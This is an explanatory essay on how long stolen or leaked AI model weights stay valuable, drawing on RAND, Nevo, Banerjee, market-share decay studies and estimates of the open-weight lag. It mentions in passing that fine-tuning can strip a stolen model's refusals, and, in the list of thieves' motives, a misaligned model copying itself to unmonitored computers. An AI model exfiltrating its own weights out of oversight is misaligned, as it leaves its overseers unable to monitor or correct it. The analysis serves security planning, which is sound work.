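# How a slowdown in AI progress would change how long a stolen or leaked model stays valuable

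## What model weights are and three ways to count their value

A trained AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a very large file of numbers called weights. To answer a question, a computer converts the text into numbers and combines them with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition. This produces a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. The computer picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. To train the model, the developer starts with random weights, runs the model on an enormous amount of text, and after each batch adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved its predictions.

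OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models private and sell access over the internet. Other developers publish open-weight models, which anyone may download. If someone steals or leaks a private model's weights, whoever has a copy (the holder) can run the model without the developer's permission. How long the copy stays valuable depends largely on how fast others build better models.

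### Costly to train, cheap to copy

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Training GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years (a GPU-year is the work one graphics chip does in a year). Both models are long out of date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey guided by more than a hundred experts, puts the cost of leading models at hundreds of millions of dollars each.

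A trained model's weights fit in a file small enough to copy quickly. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, an open-weight model from China, has 2.8 trillion weights. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) gave its download size as 1.56 terabytes. That is a little more than half a byte per weight, because Moonshot stores the weights in a four-bit format. The file fits on a two-terabyte portable drive, and a ten-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer it in about 21 minutes. The weights also take up much less space than the training data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents a family of six openly released models, lists 21.6 terabytes of training data and 758 gigabytes of weights for the largest model, a ratio of about 28 to one.

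The size of the weights helps a defender somewhat. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage points out that almost nobody, even inside an AI company, needs direct access to the weights, so a data centre can limit how fast data leaves it. But this only makes the first copy hard to take. Once someone has the file, copying it again costs the same as copying any other large file.

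According to RAND, someone who has the weights file also needs the computing power to run the model and the model's architecture, meaning the arrangement of layers and operations that the weights fit into.

Running a model is cheap for light use. RAND estimated in 2024 that it cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). When Kimi K3's weights came out, Willison found seven companies already selling access to it through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own rate of $15 per million tokens of output, or about 750,000 words. Dell's model hub lists one machine compatible with Kimi K3, a server built around Nvidia's B300 chips. A holder who wants to run one copy of such a model therefore needs equipment that is expensive but available to buy. The shortage of chips starts to become a constraint when a holder wants to run thousands of copies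 day and night.

The architecture is less of an obstacle to a thief than it sounds. RAND judged it harder to keep secret than the weights, because many engineers need to know it and it is small enough for one of them to memorise. Some of it is also visible in the weight file. In the forum discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one commenter pointed out that the file lists the size of each block of numbers, usually with an informative name, and said a thief could try the standard choices for the rest. That is one person's guess, and it assumes a fairly standard design. Kimi K3 has a less standard one, with two attention mechanisms and a system that sends each token to 16 of 896 specialised sub-networks, and reconstructing it would have taken a lot of work if Moonshot had not published it.

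Sella Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, acknowledges that a thief cannot always infer the full architecture and needs some knowledge of machine learning. But in the podcast interview that Rodriguez and Harris published as *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024), he called these obstacles "fairly small potatoes" next to producing the weights. He added that the developer can no longer monitor the model, since it runs on someone else's machines, and that a little further training can stop it from refusing dangerous requests.

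A leaked model can't be recalled. Hosting sites can take it down, which stops casual users, but anyone who has already saved the file can keep running it or post it elsewhere. The best-known case is Meta's language model LLaMA, which leaked in 2023. RAND counts it as an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time, and a leak from the French company Mistral in early 2024 as arguably a second. Nevo himself thinks the LLaMA leak was a minor security event, because Meta was giving the model to almost anyone who asked and planned to release it anyway. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, no case of outright theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. With no known stolen frontier model to track, estimates of how quickly one loses value have to rely on what happens to models that developers sell or publish.

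A copied model doesn't wear out. It will answer the same questions equally well in ten years, if somebody still has machines that run it. But everything around it changes, above all the frontier, which here means the most capable models in existence at a given date, released or not. If the frontier moves slowly, a stolen model stays close to the best for longer, which is nearly true by definition. Whether a slowdown in AI progress therefore makes theft more rewarding, and good security more important, depends on what "rewarding" means, and there are at least three ways to define it.

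### Three kinds of value

Suppose the stolen model scores *m* on a capability index, a single scale that combines the results of many benchmark tests. *m* stays fixed unless the holder improves the model, but two other scores change over time. *F(t)* is the score of the best model in existence at time *t*, and *A(t)* is the score of the best model this holder could have at time *t* without the stolen copy.

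**Time near the frontier** is how long a fixed model stays within a stated distance of the best one, that is, how long *F(t)* − *m* stays at or below some gap *d*. For example, if an amateur racing team counts last season's car as competitive when it laps within half a second of the fastest car, it stays competitive until a rival laps more than half a second faster, regardless of what else the team could have bought. The measure means little until someone chooses *d*, because a car that has fallen outside a half-second gap may stay within a two-second gap for years. For AI models, how quickly paying users leave an older model is one clue to the gap that matters to them.

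**Time ahead of alternatives** is how long the model stays better than the best one the holder could have had anyway, that is, how long *m* stays above *A(t)*. Similarly, a pirated copy of a new film is only useful to a viewer until the film arrives on a service they already pay for, even though the copy still plays just as well.

*A(t)* depends on the holder, so the same file can give one holder a longer lead than another. A state with a strong laboratory has better alternatives than a criminal gang, so its lead is shorter. But even the gang can download and run the best open-weight model if it has the chips, so nobody's lead can last beyond the moment when an open-weight model reaches *m*. For many purposes the lead ends sooner, when the developer starts selling access to the model. Theft then adds only what a subscription withholds, such as privacy, freedom from safeguards, and the assurance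 that nobody can cut off the service. If the developer publishes the weights, the lead ends that day, so RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model that is already public.

The *International AI Safety Report* uses much the same comparison when it discusses the "marginal risk" of publishing a model, meaning the risk the release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. It warns that small increases in risk, each acceptable on its own, can add up to a large one. The same warning applies to theft.

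**Fixed-use value** is what a model is worth for one particular task, however good other models become. A copied house key has this kind of value, because it opens the door until the owner changes the lock, even if someone invents better keys. The model only has to reach the level *c* that the task requires, so the condition is *m* ≥ *c*, which does not depend on *F(t)* or *A(t)*. If the task is to break into a certain kind of industrial controller, the value ends when the operators repair the controllers.

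A stolen model keeps its fixed-use value after a free model has learned to do the same job, but most of the reason for guarding the stolen model's weights is then gone. This doesn't happen with every task. Brundage mentions models trained on very sensitive data as ones whose weights would be worth protecting. If someone can extract those data from a stolen copy, a more capable model trained on public text is no substitute, because it lacks that information.

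### Nevo's answer and Banerjee's

In August 2024, Luisa Rodriguez asked Nevo whether the value of stolen weights is limited because the next generation of models will soon surpass them.

Nevo said that it depends on what the attacker wants, or on what the defender is worried about. If the worry is competition between states over who has the most capable models, the arrival of better ones matters, and the relevant measure is time near the frontier. He added that a stolen model might still put the attacker years ahead of where they would have been otherwise, which measures its value against the attacker's alternatives. He is most concerned about somebody using a model "to do something terrible". If an evaluation shows that a model can help with that, it is no comfort that the developer has an even better one a few months later. This is fixed-use value, and for this case Nevo's answer to Rodriguez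 is no.

I would not rely on the estimate of "years". *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, similarly estimates that theft could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". Both estimates make sense if the alternative to stealing a model is building one from scratch. They seem too long if the alternative is downloading one, since *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that advanced open-weight models trail the frontier by "only several months".

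Dave Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, starts from that short lag and arrives at a much lower valuation. His post is a quick one (seven minutes of dictation and an hour of polishing, by his own account), but he takes the possible motives one at a time, and this turns out to be the right way to go about it:

- selling public access to the model
- learning how the developer built it
- removing the safeguards and using the model for mass surveillance, bioterrorism or weapons development
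- selling the weights to another state
- getting hold of a model before its developer releases it
- publishing the weights for ideological reasons

He adds a case with no human thief, in which a misaligned model copies itself to computers that nobody monitors.

Banerjee doubts that selling access to a stolen model would pay, because a state such as Russia lacks the chips and the economies of scale to undercut OpenAI. If the model were unreleased, its developer could release it and win on price. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of running chips, argues instead that a competitor could serve stolen weights "at negligible marginal cost" and wipe out the original provider's advantage entirely. Several companies sell Kimi K3 at the same price as its developer, Moonshot, which suggests that outsiders can match a developer's price when they have the chips. But Moonshot published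 that model, whereas a thief would have to find customers for a stolen one. Banerjee also notes that a developer could train a model to reveal its origin in response to a secret phrase. On the whole, he seems right about a state short of chips, and *CloakLM* seems right that a well-equipped rival could erode the developer's advantage, though "entirely" goes too far.

He also expects a thief to learn little about AI research from the weights alone, which reveal the architecture but not much about how the developer trained the model. The exception would be a model trained on the company's internal documents, since anyone holding the weights might be able to get trade secrets by asking the model.

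Banerjee imagines that another government might pay $100 million or more for a frontier model's weights, but then doubts it. If open-weight models are only a couple of months behind the frontier, he reasons, the weights have little marginal value, because the buyer could wait and download something as good for free. This is a strong argument about time ahead of alternatives. However, it measures the lag from models the public knows about, and a thief may take one that the developer has not released or even finished, so the buyer's lead could be longer. Banerjee allows for this and sees decent value in such a theft if the model speeds up AI research. His example is an imaginary GPT-8 that makes research five times as fast, which a lagging country could steal and use in its own programme.

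Nevo and Banerjee hardly contradict each other. Nevo's "no" is about someone who wants to do one terrible thing, while Banerjee's low price is for a buyer who wants to be ahead. Banerjee applies no discount for open-weight models when he turns to misuse, and Nevo does not deny that better models matter to competing states. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar distinction in July 2026 when he described his two main fears about AI and national security. His primary fear is that authoritarian governments will build more powerful models than the United States has, which is a matter of relative position. His secondary fear is that somebody will use a powerful model for a cyberattack or a biological attack, and he raises this fear when he points out that nobody can withdraw weights after their release.

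Nevo and Banerjee may still disagree on one point. Nevo's reply covers the developer moving further ahead, but not open-weight models catching up. If an open-weight model could help someone cause the same catastrophic harm, Banerjee's argument would apply to Nevo's case too, and guarding the closed model would protect nobody. Whether it applies depends on the particular capability. Two models with equal scores on a general index may not be equally good at helping with a pathogen, especially if the open model's developer filtered the relevant material out of the training data.

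### One expiry date for everything

The usual mistake is to assume that a stolen model stops being valuable on a single date. Rodriguez's question can lead readers to assume this. So can the remark that weights are worth little because open models are close behind, when it is repeated without specifying which buyer it was about.

Suppose a company steals the best model in existence, which scores 100 on an index where the frontier gains ten points a year. If "near the frontier" means within five points, the model stays near the frontier for six months. If the best open-weight model reaches 100 after eight months, the stolen model stops being better than the thief's alternatives at that point. The developer also trained the model on an electricity company's confidential network plans, which the thief can extract and which will stay accurate for five years. The stolen model is therefore valuable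 for six months, eight months or five years, depending on what the thief wants from it.

If the frontier slows to five points a year from the day of the theft, the six months become twelve, as the claim about slow progress predicts. The five years don't change, because the life of the network plans doesn't depend on AI research. The eight months get longer if the developers of open-weight models slow down too. If those developers keep up their old pace, their models still reach 100 in month eight, and the thief gains nothing from the slowdown by that count.

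Applying the longest date to everything would be safe, but as Brundage stresses, strict limits on who can touch the weights slow a company's own research. Choosing too short a date is the easier mistake, because public comparisons of models suggest the shorter dates. A security team that assumed this file would stay valuable for eight months would relax its protections more than four years before the network plans went out of date.

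## Measuring how fast a model falls behind the best

For models that developers sell, sales are a better guide than benchmark scores to how far a model can fall behind before customers care. Sales show how soon customers switched to a better model, while benchmark scores show only how soon one appeared.

### From GPT-4 to the leaders of 2026

The research group Epoch AI measures model capability with its Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index from its release on 14 March 2023 until 29 February 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. As of July 2026, no later model had led for even a third as long, according to Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*. The lead changed hands 17 times after GPT-4 lost it, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

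The table below uses Epoch's scores as of 1 September 2026. The last column shows time near the frontier, using the same five-point gap as the earlier example of a company that steals the best model.

| Model | Took the lead | Days until another model scored higher | Days until the best score was five points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 352 | 548 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 104 | 233 |
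| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 56 | 133 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 28 | 77 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 49 | 180 or more |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 47 | 131 or more |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 84 or more | 84 or more |

A copy of GPT-4 stolen on its release day would have stayed within five points of the best released model for a year and a half. For GPT-5.2 Pro, the figure is a little over four months, about what one would expect when the index's frontier rises 14 points a year. But recent models vary a lot. GPT-5.3 Codex fell five points behind in eleven weeks, while GPT-5.4 Pro, released only a month later, was still within five points after almost six months.

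The number of days a model spends in first place doesn't mean much, because the top scores are often too close to separate. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points, but Epoch AI's 90 percent ranges for the two models are about seven and nine points wide. The order can also change when Epoch adds benchmarks and re-estimates the scores. GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5 in the data behind Epoch's finding about GPT-4, but by September Claude Fable 5 was 0.8 points ahead. A five-point gap is less sensitive to such revisions, though GPT-5.3 Codex passed that threshold by only half a point.

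The index also leaves out models that developers have built but not released. If OpenAI had an unreleased model better than GPT-4 by late 2023, GPT-4's time near the true frontier was shorter than it appears in the table. Even a publicly known model may not be on sale. On the leaderboard that the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) published on 16 June, Claude Fable 5 came first by four points but was unavailable at the time, so the best model on sale was Claude Opus 4.8. A thief with a copy of Claude Fable 5 would have had a better model than any customer could buy.

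To judge whether five points is the right gap, we need to know what people do when a slightly better model appears, which these scores don't measure.

### How fast customers leave

In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) measured how fast a model falls behind the best using sales data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to Kimi K3 and to models from almost every major developer. A customer can switch between models by changing one piece of text in a program, and pays the developer's posted price plus a small fee.

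The three researchers rebuilt OpenRouter's weekly sales from February 2024 to October 2026, mostly from old copies of its rankings pages in the Internet Archive. Their data cover 358 model versions from 41 developers. A version is one fixed set of weights that a developer sells under one name, so it is close to what a thief would have. They calculated each version's revenue by multiplying the tokens it processed by its prices, then divided that by the revenue of all paid versions to get its share. To measure capability, they combined Artificial Analysis's published benchmark scores into their own scale.

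The study counts a version as "frontier" if its capability is in the top tenth of all versions available in the week it enters the market. It has at least 26 weeks of data on 62 such versions. It measures each version's decline from its fourth week because customers take a few weeks to adopt a new model.

The median frontier version lost half of its revenue share within the next twelve weeks and three quarters of it within twenty. After a year it had about 4 percent of its starting share left. The half-life stayed between 10 and 14 weeks when the definition of "frontier" or the minimum period of observation changed. GPT-4o climbed to 18 percent of the platform's paid revenue and was below 1 percent a year after its launch. Claude 3.5 Sonnet held more than 80 percent in early 2025, then lost three quarters of that within four weeks of its successor's release.

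Zhang and colleagues express these losses in log points, the change in the natural logarithm of the share. Their central estimate is a loss of 3.2 log points a year, which multiplies the share by *e*^−3.2, or about 0.04, and gives the headline figure of a 96 percent fall. The plausible range is 2.4 to 3.6 log points, or 91 to 97 percent. The low end comes from the 28 frontier versions still on sale after a year, which probably did better than those that had disappeared.

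To find out which versions gained the lost share, the researchers used old versions as a reference. A version that has been on sale for at least 26 weeks at an unchanged price should stay about equally attractive from one week to the next. If the combined share of all such versions falls, something else on the market must have improved, so the researchers attributed the fall to whichever versions gained share. By this method, newer versions from rival developers accounted for 84 percent of the average first-year loss, the developer's own newer versions for 14 percent, and price cuts on older versions for none.

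Attributing about four fifths of a version's lost share to rivals is reasonable, but the figure depends on the accounting. It stays between 76 and 90 percent if the reference versions must be at least 12 to 45 weeks old, and drops to 53 percent if they must be a year old. If customers tend to stay with one developer when they upgrade, the developer's own successors account for about a third of the loss, though rivals still account for more. A before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the loss rivals cause, because comparable rivals appear more than once every two weeks. A version's share fell by about 23 percent in the four weeks after such a release, but it also fell by 21 percent in the rare four-week periods without one. Better newcomers were also not followed by larger falls than weaker ones within these periods. The researchers attribute this to overlapping releases, which is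 plausible, but it means the evidence that rivals cause the decline is weaker than the evidence for the decline itself.

The split matters to a developer considering pausing alone, because it loses most of its customers to other companies' models, but a thief's copy falls behind equally fast whoever built the better model.

Developers keep selling their models long after most customers have gone. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral stop serving a version after a median of 16 months. They usually announce the retirement at around 11 months. By then the version's share has fallen to 2.5 percent of its peak, and OpenRouter's customers have already paid 88 percent of what they will ever spend on it. A retirement date is therefore a bad proxy for when a model stops being competitive, and an even worse guide to whether somebody could still do harm with the weights.

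### Sensitivity times growth

Zhang and colleagues explain the decline with a standard economic model of how people choose between products. Each customer compares the available versions on capability and price, adds some preference of their own (perhaps one version happens to suit their software), and picks the best. Across many customers, and leaving prices aside, version *i* gets the share

*s*ᵢ = *e*^(θ*k*ᵢ) / Σ *e*^(θ*k*ₘ)

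where *k*ᵢ is the version's capability, θ (theta) is how sensitive customers are to capability, and the sum runs over everything on sale. A stolen or discontinued model has a fixed *k*ᵢ, so the top of the fraction stays the same. As other versions improve, the bottom grows and the share shrinks. If all the others improve at a rate *g*, the share decays at the rate

θ × (1 − *s*ᵢ) × *g*

A fixed model loses share at a rate equal to customers' sensitivity to capability times the growth in its rivals' capability, adjusted by the middle factor because the model's own part of the market isn't improving. This adjustment hardly matters for a model with a 2 percent share.

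Zhang and colleagues measure capability in standard deviations across the models on sale. They estimate θ at 2.74, which means that an advantage of one standard deviation multiplies a small version's share by about fifteen. The frontier advanced by 1.03 standard deviations a year, and the average frontier version had 1.6 percent of the market. The formula then gives

2.74 × 0.984 × 1.03 ≈ 2.78 log points a year.

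By the researchers' accounting, frontier versions lost 2.56 log points to other products in their first year, so the formula's estimate is about 8 percent too high. This comparison tests the formula because the researchers estimated θ without fitting it to the decline. They used customers' choices between versions at a given time, comparing models from the same developer and adjusting for price and speed.

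By the same formula, a version loses half its share when its rivals have pulled ahead by ln 2 / θ, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. That is three months of progress at the pace of 2024 to 2026, so for these customers "near the frontier" means within about three months of it. Because *g*, the growth in capability, multiplies everything else in the formula, halving it would roughly double that time, provided customers stayed equally sensitive.

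Zhang and colleagues also work out what would happen to a developer that stopped releasing models while everyone else continued. A developer with 27 percent of the market would lose 2.07 log points a year, or 87 percent of its share. If every developer of closed models stopped, each would still lose 0.53 log points, or about 41 percent, to the rest of the market. The second estimate should be treated with caution because it assumes that the alternatives, mainly open-weight models, would keep improving at the old pace even with nobody ahead of them to learn from.

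### Programming, role-play and translation

OpenRouter sorts requests into twelve uses, and the speed of the decline varies widely between them. A frontier version loses half its share of programming work in nine weeks. The same loss takes about seven months in role-play, where people chat with invented characters, and the researchers found no decline in translation.

They tested whether the formula could explain these differences. For each use, they predicted the rate of decay by estimating a separate θ from data up to May 2025 and multiplying it by the growth in capability among the versions that customers used for that purpose. They adjusted nothing to make the predictions fit. On average the predictions were very good. The median use decayed at 1.02 times the predicted rate, and a line fitted to all twelve uses had a slope of 0.96, where 1 would be perfect. When they measured decay only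 on versions released after May 2025, the slope was 1.03, though with a wide margin of error (0.63 to 1.38).

The predictions for individual uses were much less accurate, as eight of the twelve show:

| Use | Share of classified tokens | Weeks to lose half its share, measured | Weeks to lose half its share, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 50.7% | 9 | 12 |
| Science | 10.3% | 15 | 18 |
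| Role-play | 9.7% | 29 | 18 |
| Finance | 2.5% | 19 | 15 |
| Legal | 0.9% | 22 | 26 |
| Translation | 0.9% | no decline | 22 |
| Health | 0.8% | 38 | 22 |
| Trivia | 0.1% | 37 | 63 |

It also uses the growth in capability that actually occurred, so it is not quite a forecast. When growth was taken from the earlier period as well, the result was too noisy to be informative. Predicting the life of next year's model requires first predicting *g*, which the formula cannot do.

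The prediction fails most clearly for translation. Customers there adopt new models slowly, so a version keeps gaining users for much of its first year, and those gains hide later losses. When Zhang and colleagues counted from each version's peak instead, they found some decline, at about a third of the predicted rate. Even so, people who translate are content with old models. In 2026, versions more than a year old handled 12 percent of translation tokens, compared with 0.2 percent in programming.

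This fits the estimates of θ, which are 3.0 for programming, 1.5 to 2.3 for most other uses and 0.5 for trivia. A coding agent's mistake in step 12 of a 40-step job may waste the remaining steps. A slight improvement in the model is therefore worth a lot for coding, but very little for translating a hotel review. The platform's overall half-life of about twelve weeks mostly reflects programming, which accounts for half the classified tokens.

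A thief's purpose should matter in the same way. An intelligence agency that steals a model to translate intercepted phone calls may find it good enough for years, while a company that steals one to compete with the original developer at writing software will want a newer one within months. OpenRouter has no category for breaking into computers or designing weapons, so nobody has measured θ for the uses that worry security teams most. But one can still ask whether a model three months more advanced would be noticeably better at a particular misuse. If it wouldn't, the stolen copy will stay valuable for that use much longer than the sales data suggest.

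### A small share of a much larger market

A model version can lose nearly all of its market share and still earn almost as much as before if the market grows enough. Suppose a version has 10 percent of a market worth $10 million a week, so it earns $1 million a week. A year later, it has 0.8 percent of a market worth $120 million a week, so it earns $960,000 a week.

That is roughly what happened on OpenRouter, where revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year. The median frontier version still on sale after a year earned only 8 percent less than in its fourth week. But OpenRouter grew unusually fast. If the market had grown only as fast as OpenAI's or Anthropic's total revenue, the same loss of share would have cut a version's revenue by 67 to 78 percent.

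For a thief who wants to sell access, revenue matters more than market share, so a growing market would partly offset a falling share. But the stolen model would have to compete with offers that keep improving. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of capability fell by 71 percent a year, almost entirely because new versions offered more for the money. This supports Banerjee's doubts about resale as a motive.

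Neither share nor revenue measures how useful the model still is. If a new version did every job 5 percent better than the old one at the same price, and switching cost nothing, every customer would switch and the old version's share would fall to zero. Yet a customer who had to keep the old version would be only 5 percent worse off. A thief who can't get the new version is in that position, so the 96 percent fall in share doesn't mean that a year-old stolen model is 96 percent less valuable to its holder.

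A small gap between models can matter more in a direct contest than the market suggests. If a program's owner has already searched it for security flaws with a slightly better model than an intruder's, the intruder may find almost nothing. Competing states could be in a similar situation, but nobody can tell that from what software companies buy.

The customers in the study are unusual even among businesses. They use OpenRouter partly because it makes switching easy, and Zhang and colleagues describe them as the part of the market most sensitive to price and capability. Large companies with negotiated contracts are missing from the data and probably change models more slowly. Consumer apps such as ChatGPT are also missing, but their old models may lose users even faster, because developers usually move everyone to the new model on release day. Criminals and governments with stolen weights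 differ even more from the customers in the sample, because they may have no legal way to buy the newer model or may refuse to send their secrets to an American company's servers.

The twelve-week half-life is a reasonable estimate for someone who would sell a stolen model to these same customers. For someone who wants to use the model privately, the half-life is better understood as a measure of how quickly people abandon a working model when they can immediately switch to a better one.

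### Having the weights and being able to train the next model

A developer loses its market position more slowly than its individual models do, because it keeps replacing them. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish a model version from the capability that a developer carries into later versions, which consists of its data, methods, infrastructure and pretrained models.

The study measured how fast this carried-over capability loses value by tracking the gains from 47 releases that sharply improved a developer's position relative to the average of the five leading developers. These gains shrank from 0.51 standard deviations in the month of release to 0.33 after six months and 0.20 after twelve. Depending on the method, the estimated decay is 0.5 to 0.7 log points a year, or 39 to 50 percent, compared with 96 percent for a single model version. At those rates, a version loses half its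 value in about eleven weeks, while a developer's lead takes 12 to 17 months to halve.

The lower rate is much less certain than the higher one. With 47 events, one estimate has a 90 percent range of 0.17 to 1.42 log points, and another is compatible with no decay. The contrast between the two rates is also exaggerated, because a version's rate describes its share of revenue while a developer's rate describes its lead in capability, and customers turn small differences in capability into large differences in revenue.

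The frontier advances by about one standard deviation a year, so a model that never changed would lose a lead of 0.51 standard deviations in about six months. The developers in the study, who kept releasing new models, still had two fifths of their lead after a year. Being able to train successors is therefore an advantage, but when both cases are measured by capability, it is smaller than a comparison of 3.2 with 0.5 or 0.7 would suggest.

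Someone who steals a single weight file gets only one version of the model. They don't get the training data, the code, the staff or the knowledge of what failed last time, and Banerjee argued that little of this can be learned from the weights. A criminal gang could not update the model as it fell behind. A state with its own laboratory could use it as a starting point for new versions, as developers often do with their own pretrained models. If the thieves also took the training data and methods, those may stay valuable for a year or more, even after the stolen model had become ordinary.

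## Estimating how soon others would match it anyway

A stolen model's advantage over the thief's alternatives ends, at the latest, when an open-weight model matches it. In 2026 that has taken roughly four to eight months after a closed model's release. The gap is probably longer for work that benchmarks measure badly, and certainly longer if counted from a theft before the release.

### What each thief could have had instead

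A state with its own laboratories should compare the stolen model with the best one those laboratories have or will soon have. For China, this is close to comparing it with the best open-weight model, because Chinese companies publish much of their best work. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, Alibaba's closed model Qwen 3.6 Max scored about 1.5 points below Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6. A government may also have a better model that it keeps secret, in which case it gains less from theft than outsiders would think.

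A state without AI laboratories can use the best open-weight model its chips can run instead of a stolen or leaked one, or subscribe to a closed model for work it doesn't need to keep secret.

A criminal group starts from the same open-weight model, because a group that can rent enough servers to run the stolen model can also run Kimi K3 on them. The comparison has to assume the same hardware with and without the theft. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards took up to a year to match the frontier. That delay doesn't justify estimating a longer lead for criminals, because a group that owns only such cards can't run a stolen frontier model.

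A stolen model also doesn't give criminals much extra freedom from safeguards, since anyone who hosts an open-weight model can get around its safeguards. Stealing a model helps them mainly when open-weight models aren't good enough for the crime. In October 2026, Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Criminals who want attacks of this kind therefore have little reason to steal a model.

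### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI measured the lag for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The two dates were four months apart on average. The average gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 8 points, with a 90 percent interval of 7 to 11.

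The four-month average lag is based on a lenient test for catching up. Epoch re-estimates all the scores many times from resampled benchmark results, and counts the open-weight model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of these trials. If the open-weight model's central score has to be higher, the average lag grows to six months. Six months is more consistent with the eight-point gap, because a frontier that rises 14 points a year takes almost seven months to gain eight points.

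An average also hides the lag's saw-tooth pattern. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when Moonshot released it on 20 April 2026, below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier. The lag then grew by a day each day, and it would shrink only when somebody published a better model.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), found a longer lag in May. Its method comes from school testing, with models as the students and benchmark tasks as the exam questions. A model of ability *a* solves a task of difficulty *b* with probability

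*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*a* − *b*))

and CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best explain who solved what. It gives equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and rescales the result so that 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model CAISI had tested, scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On tasks that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93 percent of the time. The closest American match for DeepSeek V4 Pro was GPT-5, which was eight months old.

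The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran 70 narrow cybersecurity tests, and the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported the results in July. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* made a similar comparison for Epoch AI, using a cyber version of Epoch's index.

| Source | Published | Follower and subject | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open-weight models, general index | 4 (6 on the stricter test) |
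| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | 8 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cybersecurity | 4 |
| AISI, in Import AI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Open-weight models, reasoning about furniture assembly | 7 |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |

These estimates show no clear trend. Epoch's average rose from three months (for January 2023 to October 2025) to four. AISI's cyber lag was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, then fell to 4 to 7. CAISI's two overall figures also fell, but they describe two models tested two months apart, which is weak evidence of a trend. The undated forum post *How far behind are open models*, which used 17 benchmarks, found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1.

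The newest reports don't settle how long the lag is either. According to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), Moonshot's latest model took 93 days to match an American one, though it is still 11 or 12 points behind the best closed models on Artificial Analysis's index. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a lag of up to nine months as the United States tightens chip controls and acts to stop others from copying its models. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap at a record low of 3 percent, but we can't convert that into months without knowing how fast the leader's score is rising. On a test where the best models are close to full marks, gaining another 3 percent might take a year.

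Dario Amodei remarked in November 2026 that American firms are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Because "rarely more than" describes an upper limit, his remark is consistent with a usual lag of four to eight months, even though it sounds longer than most of the measurements. Amodei also knows what Anthropic has built but not yet released, which outside testers mostly don't.

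All these measurements show how long today's open-weight models took to match earlier closed models. Someone assessing a theft needs to estimate how long future open-weight models will take to match the stolen one. The two lags are equal if all developers keep progressing at a steady pace, but if the pace changes after the theft, the past lag may be a poor forecast.

### Why the benchmarks may flatter the followers

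DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models that were two months old. CAISI, which chose its tests before it saw any results, found it level with models that were eight months old. The two estimates differ largely because the tests differ. On problems from a 2024 Princeton mathematics competition, which anyone can look up, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite command-line programs in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

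Developers can train towards a public test, either deliberately or because the questions end up in their training data. Epoch AI suspects that makers of open-weight models do this more than makers of closed ones. The forum post's results are consistent with that, showing a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. I'd put more weight on the private figures for a thief who wants a model for real work, because real work is more like an unseen test than a published one.

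Real jobs are also longer than most test questions, so two models that look nearly equal on a short test can differ widely on real jobs. Suppose a job has 32 steps and a model can't recover from a mistake. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes 72 percent of such jobs, while one that gets each step right 97 percent of the time finishes 38 percent.

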